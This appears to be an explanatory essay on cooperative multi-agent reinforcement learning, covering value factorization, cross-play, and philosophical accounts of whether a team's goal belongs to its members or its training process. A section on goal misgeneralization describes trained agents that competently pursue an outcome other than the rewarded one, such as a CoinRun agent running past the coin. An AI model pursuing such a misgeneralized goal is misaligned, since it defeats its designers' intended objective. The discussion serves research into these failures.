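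Training on random play doesn't always solve the problem either. Wang and colleagues constructed a two-state game in which the value estimates from an additive fit to uniformly random data grow without limit. They also trained teams on nine StarCraft maps, using stored data that another team had produced while learning. VDN did poorly, and methods with more flexible factorizations did much better.

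QMIX reduces the problem in the two-button game without removing it. On the coin-toss data, the best possible monotone fit gives both pressing 1 its true value of 2 and everything else one third. At p = q = 0.2, the best monotone fit gives both pressing 0 its true value of 1 and everything else 0.22, so the members press 0 again. The switch comes when each agent presses 1 about 26% of the time, compared with 33% for the sum. (These figures are for the exact best fit, which a real network may not find.)

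A factorization that can represent every team value compatible with IGM would not have this weakness. It could reproduce the payoff table exactly with any local values that rank 1 above 0, as long as each pair of buttons appeared in the data at least once. Wang and colleagues proved that an idealized version of this method always converges to the optimal values, assuming that each member's observation reveals the full state. QTRAN and QPLEX are practical versions, but QTRAN only approximates the IGM condition and QPLEX may scale less well. A member's retained values therefore depend on how its teammates behaved in training under the two best-known methods, but not necessarily under others.

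Even a well-trained VDN member does not hold the team's payoffs. The local values from the coin-toss data, 0.625 and 0.125, would also result from a game that paid 1.25 when both agents press 1, 0.75 for a mismatch and 0.25 when both press 0. In that game, each agent's button adds to the payoff separately, so the agents have nothing to coordinate. A member's values cannot represent the goal "press the same button, preferably 1" because they also fit this game, where the agents don't need to match.

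### What a local value tracks

Sunehag and colleagues plotted the local values of one trained team over a game of Fetch, in which two agents in a small maze pick up objects and carry them to a drop point. The team receives 3 points for each pick-up and 5 for each delivery, whichever agent makes it, and each agent sees only up to four squares ahead and two to either side. The sum of the two local values rose before the team's rewards and fell shortly afterwards. Each member's own value rose mainly before the rewards that member was about to earn.

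*Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)* (2023), which adapts VDN for single agents, may help explain this. It describes VDN as assigning credit to members according to how well their own state and action predict the team's return. A member that cannot observe its teammate's deliveries cannot predict them, so its value comes to track its own deliveries. The value it keeps would then be something like an estimate of its contribution. But the evidence is one plot from a task whose reward divides neatly between the members, whereas the two-button reward doesn't divide at all.

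Such a plot also shows only the network's outputs. To find out whether a member internally represents its teammates or the team's objective, a researcher would normally train a probe, a small separate model that tries to predict something like the teammate's next action or the team's expected return from the member's memory. A two-button member has only one or two numbers to probe. With a recurrent member, a successful probe would show that the memory contains this information, but the member might not use it. To check, the researcher would have to alter that part of the memory and see whether the member's actions change accordingly.

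### Members with identical parameters

Engineers often give every member the same network weights. This speeds up learning, and according to Sunehag and colleagues it also helps with "lazy agents", members that learn to do nothing because their early mistakes would spoil what a more capable teammate has already learned. On the version of Fetch with a single narrow corridor, the VDN team without shared weights had this problem, while the team with shared weights and a label for each member's role learned the task perfectly. Sharing weights hurt performance in Checkers, where one agent earns ten times as much as the other for the same apple, because a single network had to produce values on two very different scales.

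Without labels, members with the same network and the same history must behave identically. In the two-button game this forces p = q, which doesn't lower the best reward the team can reach, because both peaks lie on that line. When a task needs separate roles, the usual remedy is to add each member's label to its observations, as Rashid and colleagues also do. The members can then act differently while sharing all their parameters.

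In a team whose members share one policy network, each member carries a complete copy of the joint policy. Given a teammate's label and history, its network would return exactly what that teammate would do. This brings the member closer to having the team's goal in one respect, because no part of the team's rule exists only in another member. But the member never has the teammate's history, and in ordinary use it doesn't run its network on the teammate's behalf. It also has no more of an estimate of the team return than it would with a separate network, because the network it copies is an actor and not a critic.

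### Partners from another team

If members carried the team's goal in a form that did not depend on their particular teammates, they should manage reasonably well with members of another team that had trained for the same task. Cross-play tests this. Researchers train several teams separately, often with nothing changed except the random seed, and then combine a member of one team with a member of another. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the cross-play score of two pairs π and π′ as the average over both ways of mixing them:

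XP(π, π′) = ½ [ J(π₁, π′₂) + J(π′₁, π₂) ]

The self-play score is the ordinary team return. In the two-button game, a team that settled on 1 scores 2 in self-play and a team that settled on 0 scores 1, but a pair with one member from each team scores 0. If a large number of training runs split evenly between the two outcomes, the average score would be 1.5 in self-play. In cross-play it would be 0.75, the same average the players would get by choosing buttons with coin tosses.

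*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives a cleaner example. Two players each choose one of ten levers and get a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Teams that trained together agreed on one of the nine and got a reward of 1. When Hu and colleagues paired members of different teams, the new pairs failed to coordinate, because nothing distinguishes the nine levers from each other and each team had picked its own. If both players chose at random among the nine, their average reward would be about 0.11. The sensible choice with a stranger is the 0.9 lever, which ordinary team training never selects.

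Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, changes the objective so that members cannot rely on such private agreements. Let φ be a relabelling of the states, observations and actions that leaves the game unchanged, such as a swap of two levers that both pay 1. Training then maximizes

E_φ[ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

with φ drawn uniformly from all such relabellings. In practice, each agent gets its own random relabelling in every episode. A convention like "lever 4" earns nothing when the partner's lever 4 is usually a different lever, so the agents learn to pull the one that pays 0.9, and they do so with separately trained partners as well. The method only addresses ties. In the two-button game, swapping 0 and 1 would change the payoffs, so there is no relabelling of the buttons to use and Other-Play training is the same as ordinary training. A team could still get stuck at 0.

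The main test was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and give a limited number of hints about colour or rank. A hint can convey more than its literal content if both players know the convention. Hu and colleagues found that Other-Play agents outscored ordinary self-play agents when paired with separately trained partners and, in preliminary results, with people. In the *TrajeDi AAMAS poster* by Lupu, Cui and colleagues (2021), Other-Play agents still score lower in cross-play (23.65) than in self-play (24.24), apparently in Hanabi, where a perfect score is 25.

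Wolski and colleagues recently tested whether the result holds when different programmers implement the method. They trained Other-Play agents in Yokai, a newer cooperative game, using 22 variants of the code with eight seeds each. Eleven variants reached the required self-play score of 5. In cross-play, pairs from the same variant averaged 4.89 and pairs from different variants 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error. Cross-play scores also tended to cluster around several separate levels, which is what one would expect if pairs of conventions either fit together or don't, as in the two-button game. The study covers one game, one base algorithm and one method for coordinating with strangers.

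*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested language models that had not trained as a team. In Hanabi, Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 with copies of itself, and o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams of one Grok 3 Mini and one to four copies of o4-mini scored between the two. The paper calls this result preliminary and contrasts it with earlier reinforcement-learning agents, which did significantly worse in cross-play than in self-play. The difference may be because the language models had no private conventions from joint training that a new partner wouldn't know.

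### No goal, or a wrong belief about the partner

A member that does well with its own team and badly with a stranger may never have had the team's goal, only habits that suited its teammates. It may also have the goal but be mistaken about what its new partner will do.

A member of the two-button team keeps pressing 1 after a new partner reduces the team's earnings from 2 to 0. Its behaviour doesn't depend on the outcome, which is a reason to say that it lacks the team's goal. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the member receives no information about its partner or the payoff. A person in the same position who cared a great deal about the result would also keep pressing 1.

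The case for a mistaken belief is that pressing 1 is the right choice for anyone who wants a high team return and expects the partner to press 1 more than a third of the time. Some failures clearly do look like mistaken beliefs. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a small Hanabi game in which Gemini 3 Pro hinted at its partner's two cards of rank 1. One was a useless duplicate that had already received the same hint, and Gemini 3 Pro expected its partner to infer that the other card was the one to play. GPT 5.2 assumed that a hint marks only cards worth playing, so it thought both were good and played the duplicate when the team had only one life. In their written reasoning, both models were trying to get a playable card onto the table, but they interpreted the hint differently.

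In that game the aim and the assumption about the partner appear separately in the models' reasoning, but they are not separate in a VDN member. After training at p = q = 0.2, its value for pressing 1 is based on an average reward of 0.4. That average could come from a payoff of 2 and a partner who presses 1 with probability 0.2, or from a payoff of 4 and a partner who does so with probability 0.1. Nothing in the member distinguishes these cases, so an observer who credits it with the correct goal and a false belief is adding a distinction the member doesn't contain. An actor keeps only p, so it provides even less evidence for separating the goal from the belief.

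A change of behaviour in response to new evidence would count in favour of the belief. A member that wants the team to succeed but is wrong about its partner should act differently once it has observed what the partner does. The two-button member can't, because it has no observations. A recurrent Hanabi player could in principle, but a player that only ever met the same teammate had no reason to learn how. In ad hoc teamwork, which McAlinden and colleagues studied, we have better reason to attribute the team's goal to a member that successfully adjusts to unfamiliar teammates as it plays than to one that merely fits its old partners. The same is true of the drones that could each observe the load and kept it in place when a teammate started pulling it away.

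## The view that the goal belongs to the training process

A trained member of the two-button team can't respond when its partner or the payoffs change. The process that trained it could, since different payoffs would have led to different policies. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, treat this kind of responsiveness as the mark of an agent. Their argument, which supports locating a team's goal in its training, runs as follows:

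1. An agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently.
2. A frozen policy stays the same when the effects of its actions change.
3. Training under the changed effects would usually produce a different policy.
4. The agent is therefore the system that includes the training process. The learned policy alone is, in general, not an agent.

The definition is meant to separate systems that act for reasons from systems that produce a good result by accident. As an example of an accident, Kenton and colleagues describe a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock would have been the same size if the pipe had been wider. By contrast, a firm that sets its price to maximize profit would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

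An observer who considers only actual behaviour can miss this difference. Orseau and colleagues proposed in 2018 that an agent is a system whose behaviour can be described more briefly in terms of an objective than without one. Kenton and colleagues object that this definition could count the rock as an agent, and that it fails for very simple choices, where no description is shorter than the policy itself. The two-button game is such a case, because "always press 1" is at least as short as "maximize the team return".

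### Changes before and after the policy is fixed

Kenton and colleagues illustrate their test with a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it slips in the opposite direction a quarter of the time. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. A mouse that goes right gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and a mouse that goes left gets it 30% of the time.

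Suppose an experimenter changes the probability that the cheese is on the right from 0.9 to 0.1. If the mouse can learn about the change before settling on a policy, it will go left and still succeed 70% of the time. If the change comes after the policy is fixed, the mouse will keep going right and succeed only 30% of the time. Kenton and colleagues call the first change a pre-policy intervention and the second a post-policy intervention. The pre-policy change is a mechanism intervention, because it alters how part of the world works early enough for the policy to adapt. To make one, the experimenter applies the same change in every trial, waits until learning has settled, and then measures the policy. A post-policy intervention affects only one later trial.

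The same method can distinguish the mouse's goal from its means of reaching it. A mouse that knows about the ice will adapt if the ice becomes more or less slippery. But if the experimenter makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position, the mouse no longer has a reason to adapt. Its position therefore mattered only as a means of getting the cheese.

A thermostat by itself fails Kenton and colleagues' test for agency. If someone rewires the heater to cool the room, the thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold. Designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so they count the thermostat together with its creation process as an agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, and add that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

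### The two-button team under changed payoffs

The table applies the test to the two-button team. It shows the outcome of training by small uphill steps from two starting points, and the reward earned by a frozen pair that always presses 1.

| Payoff for both 0 / both 1 | Trained from p = q = 0.5 | Trained from p = q = 0.2 | Frozen pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 2 (the original game) | Both press 1, earn 2 | Both press 0, earn 1 | Earns 2 |
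| 2 / 1 | Both press 0, earn 2 | Both press 0, earn 2 | Earns 1 |
| 1 / 5 | Both press 1, earn 5 | Both press 1, earn 5 | Earns 5 |

The frozen pair never changes what it does, but training from 0.5 responds to the swapped payoffs, which makes the training process look like an agent pursuing a high team return.

Training from 0.2 is harder to classify. It produces the same policy in the first two rows, so an experimenter who only swapped the payoffs would conclude that nothing had adapted. The policy changes only if the payoff for both pressing 1 rises above 4, because at q = 0.2 an agent's partner presses 0 four times as often as it presses 1.

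This is enough for the informal definition, which requires only that the policy would change under some change in the effects of actions. But Kenton and colleagues' proof that their procedure identifies agents correctly assumes that agents respond optimally to every intervention. A training process that ends at 1 when 2 was possible does not meet that assumption. It is more accurate to say that training tends to raise J from wherever it starts than that it aims at the maximum of J.

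### Which part of training would have the goal

"The training process" covers a designer, a reward function, a simulator, one or more critics and an update rule. If the training process has the goal, the next question is whether one of these parts has it.

The reward function specifies which outcomes are better, but it does not adapt to anything. The update rule adapts the two agents, but it has no particular aim, since the same code would train them to press different buttons if the payoff table rewarded mismatches. The simulator determines what the actions do, and would do the same for a team that wasn't learning.

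The critic may seem a better candidate. Kenton and colleagues analyse a simple case with one actor and one decision, in which the critic assigns a value to each possible action. The critic's objective is −(R − Y)², where R is the reward the actor receives and Y is the value the critic gave to the chosen action, so it does best when its estimates are accurate. The actor's objective is Y, so it does best by choosing the action the critic rates most highly. Their procedure classifies the actor and the critic as two agents with different objectives, neither of which is the reward itself.

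The reward reappears as an objective when Kenton and colleagues describe the same system without the critic. Keeping only the action, its effect on the world and the reward, they find one agent whose objective is the reward. This fits the two-button game, where only the whole learning loop, including the policies, adapts to raise the team return. At p = q = 0.2, a centralized critic that estimates the team return at 0.72 has no error left to correct, even though the team could get 2. The critic also doesn't have to be centralized, since accurate local critics produce the same expected updates.

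The thermostat argument also extends to the designers. If the trained drones had shaken their load, Zeng and colleagues would presumably have changed the reward and trained again. A system that includes the designers would therefore adapt too, but its goal would be a well-carried load rather than a high J. These goals can conflict when the reward function is poorly chosen, so including the designers changes what the goal is as well as where it resides.

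Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on which variables a modeller includes. In their example, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer so that it will give correct readings. If the model includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the reading, the blueprint is the decision and the correct reading is the objective. Leaving out only the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, and leaving out only the reading makes the finished thermometer the objective. All three models can be accurate. For a CTDE team, the test can show whether a chosen system adapts toward an outcome, but the modeller still has to choose where the training process begins and ends.

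### Natural selection and the organisms it produces

Biologists face a similar choice when they treat evolved things as agents that pursue goals. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes treating an organism as the agent from treating natural selection as the agent, as when people say that nature "chooses" the best traits. The first corresponds to assigning the goal to the trained team, and the second to assigning it to the training process.

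Okasha reaches the opposite conclusion from Kenton and colleagues. According to Veit's *Samir Okasha's Philosophy* (2021), Okasha thinks that treating organisms as agents is often useful, but that treating selection as an agent probably does more harm than good. Veit agrees, because treating selection as an agent has often led people to think evolution aims at something, but he notes that the philosopher Hannah Rubin has defended the practice. In *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), Okasha takes it as settled that the evolutionary process has no goal, and that this is compatible with its products having goals.

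Natural selection nevertheless seems to pass Kenton and colleagues' test. If thick fur had made animals more likely to die, selection would have produced animals with thinner fur. Someone who accepts the test must either count evolution as an agent or explain why training is different.

Unlike with natural selection, an engineer writes down the quantity that training is supposed to raise, and the algorithm calculates each update from it. Okasha argues that there is no general theoretical reason to think that selection maximizes fitness. Training often fails to find a maximum too, as the two-button team shows, but it still has a stated objective. So Okasha's conclusion about evolution does not necessarily apply to training, although it shows that a process can produce goal-directed things without having a goal of its own.

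### Parts that share a purpose

Okasha also requires an agent to have unity of purpose, meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, normally its fitness. He gives the example of an ant infected with a liver fluke. Most of the ant's behaviour helps it survive, but every evening it climbs a blade of grass and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it, allowing the parasite to complete its life cycle. A biologist who treated the infected ant as a fully unified agent would not understand its behaviour. Some male fruit flies have a similar conflict within their own genes. Genes on the X chromosome prevent these flies from making sperm with a Y chromosome, which helps the X chromosome spread but leaves the fly with far fewer viable sperm.

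A team trained on one shared reward meets this requirement fairly well, because no member can gain by making the others earn less. Like the infected ant, the drone that the experimenters took over served another purpose while the rest of the team carried on. The learning loop is less unified than the team, because the critic's updates reduce error while the actors' updates raise a score. These objectives normally work together, however, and complete unity may be too much to require. Wilson, reviewing *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, argues that a strict reading of the requirement would disqualify nearly all organisms, and that people remain agents despite much inner conflict.

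When members have identical parameters, clones may be a closer comparison. Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, argues that biologists can treat a group as an agent only if selection within it is absent or negligible, as it is in a group of clones. Even then, they can also treat each individual as an agent. In Gardner's example, a biologist can describe a white blood cell engulfing a bacterium as a cell serving its own evolutionary interests or as part of the body's response to infection. Because the best outcome for the cell is also best for the body, both descriptions lead to the same predictions, and Gardner considers them equally valid.

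Contrary to what this reasoning implies, giving the goal to the members can differ from giving it to the team, even when they share a reward. A shared reward removes conflicts of interest, but it does not guarantee that each member's best choice is part of the team's best plan. In the two-button game, an agent whose partner presses 0 does best by pressing 0 too, whereas anyone choosing for both agents would have them press 1.

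### Goals that a trained system keeps

One can accept that goals come from training and still deny that they belong to the training process. A common view in philosophy of biology is that a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection preserved it. On this view, the function of a heart is to pump blood because pumping blood is why hearts persisted. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) follows other philosophers in extending this idea to learning. If training preserves a combination of network weights because of its effects, the function of those weights is to produce those effects.

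Something can have a function without having a goal. A heart has a function but is not an agent, and Butlin says the same of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. AlexNet learned by comparing each answer with the correct label, and its answer to one image had no effect on which image came next. For a system to have a goal, Butlin requires that its learning process use information about how outputs affect later inputs and promote success over a whole episode. Reinforcement learning normally meets this requirement. A program learning an Atari game may come to favour a move that scores no points immediately because it leads to a position where the program can score. The program makes the move for the sake of what follows, in the sense that training preserved the behaviour because of what followed.

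Butlin prefers to define agents by the causes of their actions rather than by their capacity to learn. A system frozen after training still acts as it does because of a learning process of the right kind, so it remains an agent under his definition. If agents were defined by their capacity to learn, it would no longer be one. Kenton and colleagues agree with Butlin that training is important, but they disagree with him about whether the system is still an agent when training ends.

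The frozen drones would qualify under Butlin's account, since they learned to choose thrusts partly for their later effects on the load. His account concerns single systems, so it doesn't determine whether three drones trained on one reward have one goal or three. The two-button team would probably not qualify. Butlin excludes most systems that solve bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with different payoffs, because the learner's choices don't affect its later inputs. The same is true in the two-button game, so its trained policies would have a function but no goal. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, use a bandit algorithm as an example of a system their method correctly identifies as an agent.

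Butlin's account gives us a standard for judging a frozen team. If the drones drop the load, their training explains why that counts as a failure. The drawback is that two teams with exactly the same policies can differ in whether they have goals.

### An identical team with a different history

Suppose three two-button pairs always press 1. Training produced the first, a programmer wrote the second by hand, and a random number generator happened to set both probabilities to 1 in the third. No test of their current behaviour can distinguish them. If the first pair's goal depends on its training, the other two could lack that goal while behaving identically, which is odd.

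Kenton and colleagues' treatment of the thermostat provides a reply for the hand-written pair. The programmer would have written "press 0" if the payoffs had been reversed, so the pair together with its programmer passes the test. The same goes for Oliehoek and colleagues' off-line planner, which would have produced different plans for different payoffs. Nothing would have made the random pair different in a game with different payoffs, so it is like the rock in the pipe. On this view, none of the three pairs counts as an agent by itself, so the three policies do get the same verdict.

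Butlin cannot give this reply, because he attributes goals to the frozen system itself. He concludes that a system trained by supervised learning to imitate a reinforcement learning agent is not an agent, even if it behaves identically. He also concludes that the philosophers' "swampman", an exact replica of an adult human that forms by chance in a swamp, would not immediately be an agent.

Butlin's account has an awkward consequence for CTDE. Some methods first train a central policy and then train local policies to imitate it. If the imitation step uses only supervised learning, the resulting team would have no goals, while an identical team trained with MAPPO might. A defender can accept this by saying that the copies' behaviour still has a function, and that "goal" is a claim about why a system acts as it does. This position is coherent, but the distinction between the two teams then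 doesn't help predict what a finished team will do, although it still helps predict how the next version will differ if the engineer changes the payoffs.

### Frozen parameters and changing behaviour

A frozen policy can still adapt if it has memory. Suppose the two agents play 100 rounds per episode and see the payoff after every round. Both follow the same fixed rule: press 0 in the first round, press 1 in the second, and then keep pressing whichever button gave the higher payoff.

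In the original game, this pair earns 199. If an experimenter swaps the payoffs before the episode, the pair switches to pressing 0 from the third round on and again earns 199. A pair that always presses 1 earns 200 in the original game and 100 after the swap. The parameters of the rule never change, but the pair's later choices depend on the results of its earlier ones. Kenton and colleagues' procedure for a mechanism intervention is to let a system experience the change repeatedly and then measure its behavior. The frozen pair passes this test if we treat the first two rounds as the learning period.

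Training can produce rules of this kind. In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues trained recurrent networks on many related problems, giving each network its previous action and reward as inputs. A trained network could explore a new bandit problem and then settle on the better option, even though its weights were frozen. Team members that must adjust to unfamiliar teammates during an episode, as in ad hoc teamwork, need a similar ability.

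Not every flexible response is adaptation in this sense. The two drones that compensated for their hacked teammate in the 2025 experiment could have been applying an unchanged rule to an unusual load position, as a thermostat keeps the heating on longer when a window is open. A more revealing test would be to reverse the effect of one of a drone's controls, as with the rewired heater, and see whether the drone learns to use it the other way round.

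Defenders of the training view can reply that Kenton and colleagues wrote only that learned policies are not agents "in general", or that training has, in these cases, produced a policy that contains a second learning process. The second reply concedes the objection, because that learning process is part of the frozen team. If the capacity to adapt makes something an agent, then a team with the right kind of memory can be an agent after training ends. Members that never observe their reward can adapt in this way only if their observations contain other evidence of their actions' effects.

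### Policies that pursue something other than the reward

Even if the goal belongs to the training process, the trained policy may not serve it. Experiments have shown goal misgeneralization, in which a policy remains competent in new situations but uses its abilities to bring about an outcome other than the one its training rewarded.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often avoided the obstacles skilfully but ran past the coin to the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to do so by following a partner that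 knew the order. With a new partner that took the wrong order, it kept following despite collecting penalties that it could observe.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved that training for the highest average reward can leave the wrong goal in place when situations that would reveal the error are rare. In theory, this cannot happen if training instead minimizes the worst shortfall from the best achievable reward. Practical versions of that method were more robust in the experiments but did not always find the ideal policy.

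A small change to the two-button game produces the same ambiguity in a CTDE team. Each button now has a lamp above it, and both agents can see which lamp is lit. During training, button 1 always gives the higher reward and its lamp is always lit. "Press 1" and "press the lit button" then both earn 2 in every round, so no critic, centralized or local, can rate one above the other. If the higher reward and the lit lamp later move to button 0, a team that learned "press 1" earns 1, while a team that learned "press the lit button" still earns 2. Even if this switch happens in 5% of training rounds, "press 1" earns 1.95 on average, so the pressure to learn the other rule is weak.

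In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner explains why we should expect this gap. In policy-gradient training, the reward determines how strongly an update reinforces the computations that led to an action. It does not by itself give the network a representation of reward or a desire for it. An actor trained with a critic is updated this way, and it need never receive the critic's value as an input. Turner argues that we can't infer that a trained system wants reward just because reward shaped it, though he doesn't claim that it could never come to want reward.

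Defenders of the training view can welcome this argument. It separates the training objective from the policy's behavior, and moving the coin during training does lead to a different policy. On their view, the training process is still the system that adapts, and it adapts to the coin. The agent's run to the right is then a side effect of training on levels where the coin never moved.

That reply doesn't explain whose goal the run itself serves. Okasha discusses a similar case in biology, taken from the philosopher Larry Wright. Some freshwater plankton move up and down during the day, and experiments with artificial light show that this keeps the light around them roughly constant. Constant light is the goal of the behaviour, but its function, the reason it evolved, is probably something else, such as avoiding predators. Okasha also describes an older standard from Ernest Nagel, under which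 a system is goal-directed if it can reach an outcome by different routes and keeps pursuing it despite disturbances. The CoinRun agent seems to meet that standard for reaching the end of the level, although Okasha doubts that goal-directedness is a single objective property.

Under the plankton distinction, collecting the coin is the function that training gave the CoinRun policy, and reaching the end of the level is the goal of its behaviour. That goal cannot belong to the training process, which never rewarded reaching the end of the level as such. Similarly, in the game with lamps, an engineer who knows the whole training history still has to test the frozen team to find out which rule it learned.

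## A causal test for when several agents make one agent

The modeller must choose which system to test before applying Kenton and colleagues' test, and for a team that choice is most of the difficulty. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a way to choose. Under this proposal, a group counts as one agent when a model that treats it as one agent correctly predicts what the group does, including what it would do if conditions changed.

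Jørgensen and colleagues require only that the prediction succeeds. Many philosophers use a more demanding standard, often requiring the members of a collective agent to share intentions or have some understanding of each other's minds. Earlier causal work, including Kenton and colleagues' definition and an entropy-based measure of goal-directedness, dealt with individual agents.

### How the test works

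The test uses a causal model with two kinds of variables. Object variables describe what happens in one round, such as which button agent 1 presses and what reward the team earns. Each object variable has a mechanism variable, which determines how its value comes about. The mechanism for agent 1's button press is the agent's policy, and the mechanism for the reward is the payoff table.

Mechanisms can respond to each other. If agent 1 adapts to its partner, its policy depends on the partner's policy and on the payoff table. A solution of the model is a setting of all the mechanisms in which each one is the right response to the others. A model can have more than one solution, just as a game can have more than one equilibrium.

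An agent is then a mechanism that responds rationally to a utility, which is a number calculated from the object variables. A "rationality relation" defines what counts as rational by listing the acceptable policies for every possible setting of the other mechanisms. Jørgensen and colleagues mostly use best response, under which a policy is acceptable if it gives the highest expected utility while everything else stays fixed. An agent must respond acceptably in every setting, including those that never occur.

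This definition is too broad by itself, because if the utility is 0 whatever happens, every policy maximizes it and everything counts as an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a non-trivial agent as one that behaves differently under at least two settings of the other mechanisms. A member that always presses 1 fails this condition, even if an observer assigns it a utility of 1 for pressing 1. But a mechanism that responds haphazardly still counts as a non-trivial agent if its utility is constant. Calling something a non-trivial agent is therefore informative only if the stated utility rules out some behaviour.

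To get from members to groups, Jørgensen and colleagues use causal abstraction, which relates a detailed causal model to a simpler one. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) explains the idea for a neural network and a simple algorithm: the algorithm is an abstraction of the network if the two have the same counterfactual behaviour. For a group, the detailed model contains all the members, and the simpler model has one decision-maker in their place. A researcher compares the two models as follows:

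1. Match each variable in the simpler model with one or more variables in the detailed model. Some detailed variables may have no match.
2. Specify how to translate outcomes, such as a pair of button presses, and changes to mechanisms, such as a new payoff table.
3. Make a change in the detailed model, find its solutions and translate the outcomes.
4. Translate the same change into the simpler model and find the solutions there.

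The simpler model is a valid abstraction if, for every change that has a translation, steps 3 and 4 give the same set of possible outcomes, or the same probability distribution where chance is involved. The abstraction is "strong" if every possible change in the simpler model corresponds to some change in the detailed one. The group is one agent if the decision-maker in a valid simpler model responds rationally to some utility.

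### An actor and its critic

The first application is to the single actor and critic that Kenton and colleagues classified as two agents, with the actor maximizing the critic's prediction and the critic minimizing its prediction error. The actor does not respond directly to changes in what its actions do, because its best choice stays the same as long as the critic's values do. But the two together seem to pursue reward. Kenton and colleagues suggested that a one-agent model of the pair is also accurate, but according to Jørgensen and colleagues, they gave no argument for it. Jørgensen and colleagues provide one in Proposition 17.

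Suppose the world has two states. State 1 gives a reward of 1, and the other gives none. Action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.3, and action 1 with probability 0.8. The critic minimizes its error by predicting each action's expected reward, so its values are 0.3 and 0.8, and the actor chooses action 1. The one-agent model has no critic. The agent compares the same expected rewards itself and also chooses action 1.

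The table shows what happens when the probabilities or the reward change.

| State that gives the reward | Chance of state 1 after action 0 / action 1 | Critic's values for action 0 / action 1 | Actor's choice | Single agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.3 / 0.8 | 0.3 / 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| State 1 | 0.9 / 0.2 | 0.9 / 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| State 0 | 0.3 / 0.8 | 0.7 / 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The two models agree for any other numbers too. Let s be the chance of state 1 after some action, and let r₀ and r₁ be the chances of a reward in states 0 and 1. The critic's value for that action is

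s · r₁ + (1 − s) · r₀

which is exactly the expected reward that the single agent maximizes. Both models therefore pick the same action in every case, provided they break ties the same way. Proposition 17 concludes that the one-agent model is a strong abstraction of the pair and that its agent has the reward as its utility.

The proof covers a single decision and assumes that the critic has fully adjusted to each change. If the critic still had its old values of 0.3 and 0.8 after the probabilities changed to 0.9 and 0.2, the actor would keep choosing action 1 and earn 0.2 on average instead of 0.9. The one-agent model can't predict this mistake because it has no variable for the critic. The agent in Proposition 17 consists of the actor and a critic that is still learning, but engineers discard the critic after training and deploy only the actor.

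### Two agents with one reward

Jørgensen and colleagues show that a shared reward is not enough to make two agents into one. Their example is the two-button game under another name. Each agent chooses a button without randomizing and best-responds to the other.

Neither agent gains by switching alone when both press 0 or when both press 1, so both pairs are solutions. A single agent that controlled both buttons would have only one solution, both pressing 1. The detailed model has two possible outcomes and the one-agent model has one, so the one-agent model is not a valid abstraction. (If the agents could randomize, each pressing 1 a third of the time would be another solution, though not one where training would settle.)

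Two best-responders can be one agent in an easier game, where each button adds its own amount to the reward. Without ties, each agent has one best button whatever its partner does, so the only solution is the one a single agent would choose. The pair fails the test only if the payoff tables under consideration include some where the agents have to coordinate.

Jørgensen and colleagues then change what counts as rational. Under "first mover" rationality, an agent evaluates each of its actions assuming the others will best-respond to it. This requires beliefs about which other parts of the model are agents and what their utilities are. In the two-button game, a first mover can expect its partner to press the same button it does, for a reward of 1 if both press 0 and 2 if both press 1. With accurate beliefs, the only solution is now for both agents to press 1, so the pair counts as one agent.

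This result depends on how the agents break ties. If both matching pairs gave a reward of 1, a first mover could rationally press either button, and one agent might press 0 while the other pressed 1. Hu and colleagues' players had the same problem with nine identical levers. In such cases, first movers also need a shared convention to act as one agent.

First movers can do worse than best-responders when a partner malfunctions. If agent 2 gets stuck on 0, a best-responder switches to 0 and the team earns 1, while a first mover keeps pressing 1 and the team earns 0. The test does not detect this difference because the one-agent model treats both buttons as one decision, so it cannot represent a change to only one member's policy. Zeng and colleagues made this kind of change when they took over one of their three drones. The test therefore does not show whether a team can compensate for a faulty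 member.

### Two actors with one critic

A CTDE team can have several actors and one centralized critic. Jørgensen and colleagues do not analyse this combination, but we can infer the result from their two examples.

In the two-button game, an exact critic gives each pair of buttons its true payoff, and each actor tries to maximize the critic's value. As in Proposition 17, we can replace the critic's values with the rewards they predict and remove the critic from the model. This leaves two best-responders with a shared reward, and the game still has both of the earlier solutions. So we can't merge the two actors into one agent unless something in training selects the better solution.

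Accurate local critics would give the actors the same expected updates, so this selection does not come from the critic. Lyu and colleagues call the trap in the Climb Game a "shadowed equilibrium", in which an action looks bad because it earns a good reward only when the partner also chooses it.

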